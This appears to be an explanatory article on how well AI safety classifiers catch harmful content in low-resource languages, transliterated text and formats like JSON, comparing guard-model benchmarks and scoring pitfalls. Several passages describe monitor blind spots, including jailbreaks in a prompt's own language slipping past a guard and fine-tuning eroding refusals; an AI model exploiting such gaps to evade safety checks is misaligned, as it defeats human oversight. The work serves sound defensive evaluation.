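# How well safety classifiers detect harmful content in low-resource languages, code and unusual output formats

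## Safety classifiers that run beside a customer-tuned model

A safety classifier is a model that labels the text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe, so that other software can block the unsafe text. Many recent classifiers are language models trained to produce labels instead of conversation. Researchers call these guard models, and use the term interchangeably with "safety classifiers". Developers train most of them mainly on prose in English and a few other widely used languages. But users also write in Hausa, in Urdu spelled with Latin letters or in two languages at once, and AI systems produce program code, tables and shell commands as well as prose. A classifier that catches a harmful paragraph in English may miss the same content in one of these other forms.

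The gap matters most where customers can retrain the model that the classifier monitors. In a hosted fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, and the provider trains one of its own models further on them and runs the tuned model on its servers. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on May 7, 2026, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists fine-tuned models among those its classifiers cover.

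### The path of one request

A furniture retailer might tune a model to answer only in JSON, a text format that stores information as labelled fields. A shopper might then ask it, in English, when the Leeds branch opens.

The question goes first to a prompt classifier. Bedrock, the AWS service for running models, checks the prompt in parallel against every filter the customer has chosen, a set called a "guardrail". If a filter fires, Bedrock discards the model's output and sends the shopper a message that the retailer wrote in advance (AWS, *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*). Developers can also tag the user's own words so that the filters skip system instructions, search results and earlier turns (AWS, *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*).

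Microsoft runs prompts through several classifiers on its Azure service. The main ones cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each at one of four severity levels from safe to high. When a rating exceeds the threshold for its category, Microsoft blocks the request and returns an error naming that category.

The shopper's question is harmless, so it reaches the tuned model, which writes something like `{"branch": "Leeds", "opens": "08:00"}`. The response classifier now has to judge that line. For a guard model the input is longer than the line itself. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open guard models, describes an input made up of a task definition, a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the dialogue and the required output format. The guard model returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" and a category; for a response it adds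 a line on whether the assistant refused. (A classifier that judges the response together with the prompt that produced it is an exchange classifier.)

Bedrock then returns the response unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with the blocked message. AWS charges for generating even a replaced response, because the check runs after the model has written it. Checking this late is awkward for applications that display text as the model writes it. Most open guard models judge only finished responses, so the Qwen Team also built a version that labels each token (a word or fragment of a word) as it appears.

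One reason to check both the prompt and the response is that a borderline question can have a harmless answer, and providers differ on the stage at which to block it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds the same disagreement in public benchmarks. Some label borderline prompts safe, apparently on the assumption that the model will respond well, while others label them unsafe to keep them from reaching the model. As a result, prompt labels conflict across datasets more than response labels do.

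### What separation protects

A model's own refusals are a poor last line of defence once a customer has trained it, even a customer with no bad intentions. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on ordinary datasets for tasks such as arithmetic, commonsense questions and news classification. Averaged over twelve of these datasets, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer rose from under 5% to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the set of prompts. The spread behind those averages is enormous. Llama 3 tuned on AG News, a news-classification set, gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the prompts in AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests; tuned on the instruction-following set OpenHermes, it gave them to 85.6%. (A moderation model did the scoring for at least part of this work, so some of the figures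 inherit whatever that model misses in tuned output.)

A separate classifier does not degrade in this way, because the customer's training does not change its weights. The provider can also improve it without retraining the customer's model. AWS updates the models behind its filters automatically, and developers can run the filters on text without calling the model they protect. Microsoft also evaluates each tuned model before release and records whether it is deployable.

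A customer who cannot retrain the classifier may still be able to make it more lenient. Microsoft lets customers configure its safety settings, at least for certain models, and on Bedrock customers assemble the guardrail themselves.

The larger limitation is that the customer's training changes the text the classifier must check. The furniture retailer's model now produces field names, brackets and short values instead of sentences. If a health charity tunes a model to answer only in Hausa, a West African language, the response classifier must check unfamiliar text even when users write their prompts in English. Microsoft trained and tested the four main text classifiers described above in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages, which include Hausa. Neither customer has weakened the classifier, but both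 now depend on it for text unlike most of what its developers tested.

Aliev and colleagues make a related argument against external classifiers: they may miss harmful responses triggered by syntax a model has newly learned. This is plausible, but the paper did not measure it. In their comparison, Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter guard model, missed 6.5%, 6.7% and 53.6% on three standard sets of harmful prompts. Those sets contain ordinary requests, so the results don't measure how well it detects harmful content in learned formats.

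Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers incoherent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows examples in which this happened and the safety judgments on those answers became unreliable. An automated evaluation will still label an incoherent answer, even though there may be no correct label for it.

### One sentence in several surface forms

Surface form is how content is written (its language, script, syntax and layout), as opposed to what it says. The rows below contain roughly the same information.

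| Surface form | Example |
|---|---|
| English prose | The shop opens at eight in the morning. |
| Hausa prose | Ana buɗe shagon da ƙarfe takwas na safe. |
| Urdu in its usual script | دکان صبح آٹھ بجے کھلتی ہے۔ |
| Urdu, transliterated | Dukaan subah aath baje khulti hai. |
| Urdu and English, code-switched | Shop subah aath baje open hoti hai. |
| JSON | `{"shop": {"opens": "08:00"}}` |
| Comment in Python code | `# shop opens at 08:00` |

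Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one. People who write Urdu in Latin letters follow no single spelling, so *dukaan* may also appear as *dukan*, and a classifier that has learned one spelling may not have learned the other. Even chat models lose some of the meaning in transliterated text. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) reports that comprehension of Bangla fell from 89.06% to 83.77% when the input switched to Latin letters. Code-switching, the use of two or more languages within one sentence or message, can put words that are ordinary in their own languages into unfamiliar combinations.

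A low-resource language is one with little digital text and little labelled data for training models. A language may have newspapers and an encyclopaedia online but almost no examples labelled as harmful or harmless. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English account for 48.5% of its 1.19 million training samples, and thirteen named languages account for about 94%. Coverage of the other languages depends heavily on cross-lingual transfer, meaning skill in one language that a model gains from training on others.

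### Counting the errors

To score a classifier, researchers compare its verdicts with the labels in a benchmark. A harmful item that the classifier flags is a true positive (TP), and one it lets through is a false negative (FN), or miss. A harmless item that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and one it passes is a true negative (TN). The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

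$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Most guard-model papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

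In an example with invented numbers, a tuned model produces 1,000 responses in each of two languages, A and B, and 50 of each set are harmful. The classifier's recall is 0.90 in A and 0.60 in B. Its false-positive rate is 2% in both, which means 19 false alarms among the 950 harmless responses in each language.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Harmful responses missed | 5 | 20 |
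| False alarms | 19 | 19 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Four times as many harmful responses reach users in language B as in language A, but F1 falls by less than a quarter. Precision also falls, because the classifier correctly flags fewer responses while raising the same number of false alarms.

Different mixes of errors can also produce the same F1. A different classifier that missed only 5 harmful responses in language A but raised 53 false alarms would also have an F1 that rounds to 0.61. A provider worried about dangerous instructions would much prefer this classifier, but one whose customers are complaining about blocked invoices might not.

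F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful items in the test set. If half of the 1,000 responses were harmful instead of 5%, the same classifier with the same recall and false-positive rate would score 0.94 in language A and 0.74 in language B. Its F1 on a balanced benchmark in language B (0.74) is therefore close to its F1 on realistic traffic in language A (0.79), even though it misses 40% of harmful responses in B and only 10% in A. F1 can be safely compared across languages only when the test sets have similar proportions of harmful content, and even then recall and the false-positive rate are worth reporting separately.

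A classifier's score also depends on where it draws the line between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard labels some items "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe and its loose mode counts as safe. On Aegis, an English prompt benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 (on a scale of 100) of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the same model scores higher in loose mode, with 81.3 compared to 68.8 in strict mode. The Qwen3Guard report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode on each benchmark. Averaging the same table with either mode held fixed gives about 86, which is closer to what a provider who has to pick one setting should expect.

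Benchmark labels also contain mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on the guard model of the same name, attributes a substantial share of the model's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. A reasonable moderator would also have flagged some of the prompts counted as false alarms.

### Two reasons for a miss

The 20 misses in language B could have two different causes. If the charity's model explains in Hausa how to defraud a pensioner, the classifier may not process Hausa well enough to recover the meaning, and may return "safe" for that reason. Or it may recover the meaning but still return "safe" because its training never tied that meaning, in that form, to an "unsafe" verdict. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, call the first a capability failure and the second a policy failure. They tested this distinction on two guard models with altered English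 text.

A policy failure and a capability failure produce the same recall but need different remedies. In a policy failure, the classifier has the information it needs but makes the wrong decision, so more labelled verdicts can correct it. They do little for a capability failure, where the classifier can't read the text. That requires a classifier that can read the language, or a step that converts the text into a form the existing classifier can read. Lowering the threshold for "unsafe" mostly adds false alarms when the classifier can't read the text.

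It is hard to tell from the outside whether guard models in low-resource languages more often fail to recognise harm or recognise it and fail to flag it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers some evidence from chat models. With a Qwen model and prompts in Amharic, a classifier labelled 83.6% of the harmful prompts as harmful, yet the model still failed to refuse 52.1% of all the harmful prompts after an intervention guided by the classifier. At least 35.7% of the harmful prompts were therefore labelled harmful but not refused, so the harm was detectable in a good part of the failures. This is suggestive, but it may not apply to guard models, which flag content rather than refuse requests. A guard model with less training in Amharic might not recognise the harm at all.

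A provider can narrow down the cause by translating the missed responses into English and running the classifier again. If it still returns "safe", language is probably not the main problem, and the safety policy or the benchmark label is worth checking. If it now returns "unsafe", the surface form made the difference, though either failure could be the cause. This check requires a faithful translation, and translation tools are often weakest in the languages where it would be most useful.

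## Detection scores across languages

A simple way to test a classifier in another language is to translate harmful English text and count how much of it the classifier still flags. Most published multilingual scores come from some version of this test. Scores are usually lower in other languages than in English, but the size of the drop varies widely. In Arabic, one guard model loses less than a point of F1 and another loses thirty.

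### The 2024 test suite

*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) compared four open guard models on prompts from seven datasets. Four of the datasets already covered several languages. The other three (Aegis, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set) were only in English, so the researchers used Google Translate to translate them into eight languages. They grouped the eight languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Chinese, German and Russian counted as high-resource, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian as medium, and Bengali and Swahili as low.

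The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for English and for the other languages combined. RTP-LX is one of the datasets that were multilingual from the start.

| Guard model | Aegis, English | Aegis, other | ToxicChat, English | ToxicChat, other | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 84.6 | 35.3 | 81.1 | 47.4 | 92.1 | 43.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 85.0 | 79.0 | 63.8 | 43.9 | 86.9 | 86.6 |
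| Llama Guard 2 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 35.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 46.3 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 45.3 |

MD-Judge, a fine-tuned version of the language model Mistral 7B, loses between 34 and 49 points. It scores almost the same as Aegis-Defensive on the English Aegis set, but Aegis-Defensive scores more than twice as high in the other languages. Training on Aegis data helps Aegis-Defensive on that set. Llama Guard 3 loses only about 4 or 5 points on these sets, but its English scores are much lower.

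Llama Guard 3 scores low on RTP-LX even in English, so translation can't be the main cause. When Yang and colleagues added the dataset's definition of harm to the model's instructions, its score rose from 49.4 to 60.2 in English and from 45.3 to 50.2 in the other languages. Part of the low score therefore came from a difference between the model's and the dataset's definitions of harm. But the change also widened the gap between English and the other languages from 4 points to 10. For Llama Guard 2, the same change narrowed the gap from under 5 points to under 2.

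The researchers broke down scores by resource level for one guard, Aegis-Defensive. On Aegis, its score falls from 85.0 in English to 82.6, 77.9 and 66.7 in the high-, medium- and low-resource groups. On ToxicChat, it falls from 63.8 to 53.7, 45.0 and 23.1. This order is expected, but the low-resource group contains only two languages, and machine translation is probably worst in them, so some of the harmful content may have been lost in translation before the guard classified the text.

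False alarms also account for part of the fall in scores. Aegis-Defensive flagged harmless prompts far more often in low-resource languages. Because the study treats every prompt in the XSafety dataset as harmful, over-flagging raises the score there, and the guard's F1 rose from 67.6 in English to 73.1 in the other languages.

Yang and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are texts meant to bypass a model's safety rules, using MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts translated into several languages. MD-Judge had an F1 of 37.1 on the non-English prompts alone. Its F1 was 99.6 when an English jailbreak text preceded the same prompts, and 13.2 when the jailbreak texts were in the prompts' own languages. MD-Judge apparently responded much more to the English jailbreak text than to the harmful request. The English and non-English jailbreak texts came from different attack methods, so language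 may not explain the whole difference, but MD-Judge is unlikely to catch an attacker who translates both the jailbreak text and the request.

### Two widely used benchmarks

Many of the later per-language scores come from two test sets, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. *BabelSafe* (2026), for example, compares its own guard with eleven others on a new test set and six older ones, including these two.

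For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built PolyGuardPrompts from the test portion of WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts paired with model responses. GPT-4o translated each pair, listed possible errors in its translation and then revised it. The dataset has 1,709 pairs in each of 17 languages, or 29,053 in total. The researchers copied the labels from the English originals to every translation.

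Three bilingual annotators checked the translations of 50 items per language, drawn from the combined training and test data. They rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdicts on harm almost always matched between the original and the translation (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.94). Individual annotators agreed with each other much less, at 0.46, so the benchmark carries over disagreements about harm from its English source.

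*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that only 16.6% of the responses in PolyGuardPrompts are unsafe, which is about 284 per language. Missing three more harmful responses therefore lowers a guard's recall by a full point, so differences of a point or two between languages mean little. A classifier that flagged every response would have an F1 of 28, so a score of 45 or 50 is closer to useless than it looks.

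RTP-LX tests whether a guard recognises toxic prompts. Its English version has 999 prompts. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) describes how professional translators produced some of the prompts in other languages from an earlier English set, while writers composed others by hand to draw out toxic text specific to a culture. The prompts tend to be short, so a guard can do well on RTP-LX by recognising abusive language, even if it cannot follow a long answer that explains how to commit fraud.

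### Arabic and the European languages

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives response F1 on PolyGuardPrompts for most well-known open guards. The last column shows the average for the eight languages the report does not list separately.

| Guard model | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 62.8 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 65.4 |
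| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.4 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 65.2 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 53.9 | 48.3 | 52.6 | 49.9 | 48.2 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B, strict) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 78.6 | 77.5 |

The Qwen Team was testing its own product, but its scores for competing classifiers look sound because they nearly match those Kumar and colleagues got on the same benchmark. The Qwen Team's averages were 65.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 74.0 for PolyGuard, while Kumar and colleagues got 65.7 and 74.1.

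WildGuard, whose developers trained it on English data, loses about 3 points in Spanish and Russian and 30 in Arabic. Script alone doesn't explain this, since Russian and Chinese don't use Latin letters either and WildGuard handles both fairly well. Nor is Arabic a low-resource language; Yang and colleagues put it in the middle group with Korean. On RTP-LX, WildGuard also fails in a language written in Latin letters:

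| Guard model | English | Spanish | Korean | Indonesian | Arabic | Thirty others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 37.6 | 29.5 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 42.7 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 80.3 | 52.9 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 76.1 | 71.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
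| Qwen3Guard (4B, strict) | 91.6 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 73.8 | 84.8 | 79.8 |

WildGuard's score of 17.3 in Arabic means a recall of about 10%, if at least half of its flags were correct. Its English score would put it near the top of the table.

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard were both trained on Arabic safety examples, and their scores on Arabic responses are within a point of their scores on English ones. The most likely explanation is that safety training in English transfers well to European languages but poorly to Arabic, and that a guard therefore needs Arabic examples. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the guards also differ in their underlying language models. If the explanation is right, Qwen3Guard's high Arabic score is weak evidence of how well it performs in languages for which it had few or no safety examples.

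It is less clear what fails to transfer between languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that a guard can understand a language and still do badly in it because its training never covered the distinction between safe and unsafe content in that language. A low F1 score in Arabic is equally consistent with this policy failure and with a failure to understand Arabic.

Llama Guard 4 scores lower than Llama Guard 3 on responses in every language in the table, by 3 points in English and almost 16 in Arabic. A provider that tested only English before moving to the newer version would have badly underestimated the loss. ShieldGemma's response scores barely change between languages, but they are poor in all of them, including English, where it scores 54.

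Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode lowers its scores more in other languages than in English. The RTP-LX scores above are for strict mode, which counts "controversial" items as unsafe. In loose mode, the 4-billion-parameter version drops from 91.6 to 73.8 in English, from 84.8 to 40.5 in Arabic and from 79.8 to 40.7 in the thirty other languages. It must therefore be labelling a larger share of toxic prompts "controversial" rather than "unsafe" in those languages than in English. A customer who chose loose mode because it worked acceptably in English would get a much more permissive classifier in Arabic.

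### Low-resource languages behind the averages

None of the languages listed separately in these tables is low-resource. The other eight languages in PolyGuardPrompts are also well known: Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their data does not cover low-resource languages, because the models available for those languages were not good enough for their method.

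Even among these eight languages, an average can hide poor detection in some of them. WildGuard averages 58.8 across the eight, six of which are European. If it scored about 71 in each European language, as it does in Spanish and Russian, its average for Hindi and Thai would be about 22. If it scored only 65 in each European language, its average for Hindi and Thai would be about 40.

*HaloGuard 2.0* reports a response F1 of 83.1, averaged over the 17 languages, for a newer guard with 0.8 billion parameters. This is 5 points above the best Qwen3Guard score. The guard misses 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. With about 284 harmful responses per language, that is roughly 13 misses in English and 63 in Hindi, out of 360 across all 17 languages. The overall score probably overstates the guard's performance, because its developers generated corrective training data from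 seeds drawn from failures on this benchmark, although no test item appears in the training set. This makes the high miss rate in Hindi more striking. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also claims the highest average response F1 among the guards it compares, but an average doesn't show how well a guard performs in its weakest languages.

RTP-LX covers more languages, with thirty in its "others" group. Qwen3Guard's size affects its scores more in these languages than in English. In strict mode, the versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters have F1 scores of 90.2, 91.6 and 92.1 in English, and 72.2, 79.8 and 83.9 in the thirty other languages. The largest version therefore gains about 2 points over the smallest in English and almost 12 in the other languages, which suggests that the smaller versions fail partly because they understand these languages less well. On PolyGuardPrompts, where the languages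 are more widely used, moving from 4 to 8 billion parameters brings no improvement in strict mode.

Results for individual languages are scarcer. Kumar and colleagues measured recall on separate collections of toxic text in English, Portuguese, Thai and Ukrainian:

| Classifier | English | Portuguese | Ukrainian | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.0 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| DuoGuard | 93.7 | 74.2 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
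| Aegis-Defensive | 80.3 | 86.5 | 62.8 | 67.3 |
| Google's moderation service | 95.2 | 97.6 | 86.6 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 85.3 | 84.3 | 65.2 | 46.5 |

DuoGuard, an open multilingual guard, catches 94% of the toxic English texts but less than 1% of the toxic Ukrainian ones. The English and Ukrainian texts are not translations of each other, so the Ukrainian ones may be harder to classify, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The test also includes only toxic texts, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Aegis-Defensive has the best recall in Thai, but Yang and colleagues' finding about its false alarms is a reason to check how much harmless Thai text it flags before choosing it.

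For languages with even fewer resources, *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two guards' verdicts with human judgments of responses to harmful prompts, using 50 prompts per language. The guard it calls Qwen Guard agreed with the humans on 100% of the Korean cases, 86% of the Bengali, 86% of the Telugu and 70% of the Swahili. Gemma Guard agreed on 88%, 80%, 76% and 64% respectively. The Swahili test, where Qwen Guard got 15 of the 50 cases wrong, is close to the charity's problem described earlier because the guard has to judge answers to harmful requests in an African language.

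With so few cases, the true Swahili figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%, but a drop from 50 correct cases to 35 is too large for chance to explain. The human judges read Korean translations made by GPT-5, so some disagreements may be translation errors. Agreement also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Benchmarks with locally written material are still rare. One of them, *UbuntuGuard* (2026), covers African languages and also reports its highest scores in English for every model family.

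### Nine translated languages in SEALSBench

The largest test is in *SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 29,604 English prompts and translated them with Google Translate into Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Burmese and Tagalog. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chat models, and the ordinary harmful ones from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. For the jailbreaks, the researchers took harmful questions from four other datasets and disguised them with nine known attack methods. They set aside a tenth of the data for training and validation and used the remaining 266,444 prompts for testing.

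On ordinary harmful prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 58.8% in English and 49.6% in the other nine languages. The recall of OpenAI's moderation service fell much further, from 59.7% to 29.4%. The classifiers' similar English scores did not predict the gap between them in the other languages.

The smallest guard in the comparison, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, had a recall of about 45% both in English and in the other languages. Its precision on the full test set was 36%, the same as the share of harmful prompts in that set, so it did no better than flagging 45% of all prompts at random.

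For jailbreaks, Shan and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3's score falls 18 points, from 58.8% on plain harmful prompts in English to 41.0% on disguised prompts in all ten languages, including English. This fall combines the effects of the disguise, the language and a change in the source of the questions. The 9-point fall on ordinary prompts is the better estimate of how much translation lowers the score.

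The researchers then trained a guard of their own. They started from SeaLLM, a 7-billion-parameter chat model for Southeast Asian languages, and used low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + AB$$

where $A$ has only 8 columns and $B$ only 8 rows. For a square matrix of SeaLLM's width (3,584 by 3,584) the correction has about 57,000 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 13 million in the matrix itself. The training set held 14,800 prompts across the ten languages.

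| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLM 7B, instructions only | 15.1 | 89.5 | 25.8 |
| SeaLLM 7B with NeMo, a ready-made guardrail toolkit | 49.9 | 77.2 | 60.6 |
| SeaLLM 7B with adapter (SEALGuard) | 97.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| SeaLLM 1.5B with adapter | 96.5 | 98.2 | 97.3 |

The unadapted model could already read these languages, but its recall on harmful prompts was only 15%. Adapting it with a fairly small number of labelled examples raised recall to 97%, apparently by fixing a policy failure. Fluency in a language therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether a model will flag harm in it.

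The 97% figure may overstate how well SEALGuard detects harm. All the harmless prompts in both the training and test data come from Alpaca, and the harmful ones come from other datasets. A classifier can learn to tell these sources apart by topic and phrasing, and would then score very well without having learned much about harm. The researchers kept every translation of a given prompt on the same side of the split, so SEALGuard can't have memorised test prompts in another language. But Alpaca contains few harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a weed, and these cause false alarms in practice. SEALGuard is probably better than Llama Guard in Lao or Burmese, but it is unclear by how much on prompts that people wrote in those languages.

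### Models that refuse less often in English

Research on chat models has produced apparently contrary evidence. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent each MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models, collecting 1.9 million responses. Each configuration is a model with particular settings for how randomly it picks words. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and 22 of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers more often in English than in low-resource languages.

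The 22 configurations are all sixteen of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five Claude ones. Since the 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, the count of 22 overstates how widespread the pattern is. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. DeepSeek's overall failure rate is about 3%, which leaves little room for a large difference between languages. GPT models often showed the expected pattern, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese.

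Failure to understand the Bengali prompts probably does not explain why Grok gave fewer harmful responses to them. The researchers found incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses overall, and after they corrected for it, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points worse than every low-resource language. They also repeated the study on a sample of XSafety prompts and again found the reversal in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had dropped out. The reversal is therefore not limited to one benchmark, but which models show it depends on the prompts.

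Zhang, Patel and colleagues separated several possible causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Their model of the chance that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

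The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first bracket describes the model, with $\theta_j$ for its general safety and $\delta_{jL}$ for an adjustment to the language. The second describes how hard it is to respond safely, with $\beta_i$ for the prompt, $\gamma_L$ for the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ for that prompt in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The three terms that depend on language are zero in English.

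In an invented example where $\alpha = 1$, $\theta = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the chance of a safe response in English is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. If Swahili adds 0.2 to the difficulty of all prompts and another 0.8 to this one, the chance falls to $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. For a model with a $\delta$ of 0.5 in Swahili, it would be $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%.

In these terms, Grok's non-reasoning versions have low general safety and mostly positive adjustments outside English, but $\tau$ shows weak spots in low-resource languages. After the researchers allowed for each language's general effect, 44% of prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the seven other languages. The hardest combinations of prompt and language were often about theft and weapons. A model can be safer on average in Swahili than in English and still give dangerous answers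 to some Swahili requests that it would refuse in English.

The study covers no open models, which most guard-model research is meant to protect. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports high attack success in low-resource languages for an open 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, so the older expectation still holds for at least some open models.

This doesn't contradict the falling scores of guard models, because safety tests for chat models and classifiers measure different things. A chat model that can't understand a harmful request in Swahili, for example, usually can't fulfil it, and its useless answer counts as safe, which can raise its safety score. If a classifier labels the same request "safe" because it can't understand it, that counts as a miss and lowers its score.

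The tests also treat excessive caution differently. A chat model that refused every request in Bengali would get a perfect score on a set of harmful prompts, whereas a classifier that flagged all Bengali text would lose precision on any benchmark that includes harmless items. Whether a chat model refuses also depends both on whether it recognises the harm and on how the developer trained it to weigh helpfulness against safety.

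Refusal rates help a provider estimate how much harmful text will reach the response classifier in each language. Suppose a model has Grok's failure rates on these prompts, 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and the classifier misses 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Bengali. (These miss rates are *HaloGuard 2.0*'s figures for English and Hindi, with Hindi standing in for Bengali as an illustration.) About 1.0% of the English prompts and 2.7% of the Bengali ones would then lead to a harmful response that reaches the user. The system as a whole would be safer in English, even though the model alone is safer in Bengali. At these failure rates, the system would be safer in Bengali only if the classifier's miss rate there were less than about 1.8 times its rate in English.

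## What multilingual benchmarks leave out or mislabel

Scores on translated English items measure how well a classifier recognises harms from English-language datasets after translation. The health charity also needs to know how well the classifier handles requests that Hausa speakers come up with themselves, about local remedies, clinics and rumours, in wording that no translation tool would produce.

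### Translation, adaptation and writing from scratch

Researchers build multilingual tests in three main ways:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation of English items | Changes in a classifier's verdict on the same item between languages | Local harms, slang and dialect, and any harm lost in translation |
| Adaptation by speakers | Mistranslations, and references that make no sense locally | Harms with no English counterpart |
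| Writing from scratch | Local harms in everyday wording | A like-for-like comparison with English |

Translation gives the cleanest comparison between languages because the subject matter stays the same. WildGuard scored 30 points lower on responses in Arabic than on the same responses in English. But translation can remove the harm. If a tool softens a threat into a complaint and the item keeps its "harmful" label, a classifier that correctly passes the complaint is counted as missing harmful content.

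*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, describes two problems in building SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English. ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers, so its developers switched to Baidu Translate for SafetyBench. They also dropped a category on sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers to political questions differed.

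LinguaSafe, a benchmark in 12 languages, mixes translated, adapted and native prompts. Its developers combine machine translation with rewriting by a language model and correction by people. According to Mustafa and Wu, this cut the translation error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. Many translation errors leave the harm intact. Kumar and colleagues' annotators almost always gave the same verdict on an original and its translation, though the languages they studied were better resourced. Still, at an error rate of 71%, mistranslation probably accounts for some of a classifier's apparent misses in Bengali.

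Adapting a dataset to another language usually fixes the wording but keeps the English list of harms. LinguaSafe's categories are still Western in origin. CultureGuard, another dataset, replaced American Social Security numbers with Aadhaar numbers, the Indian equivalent, but kept the same harm categories.

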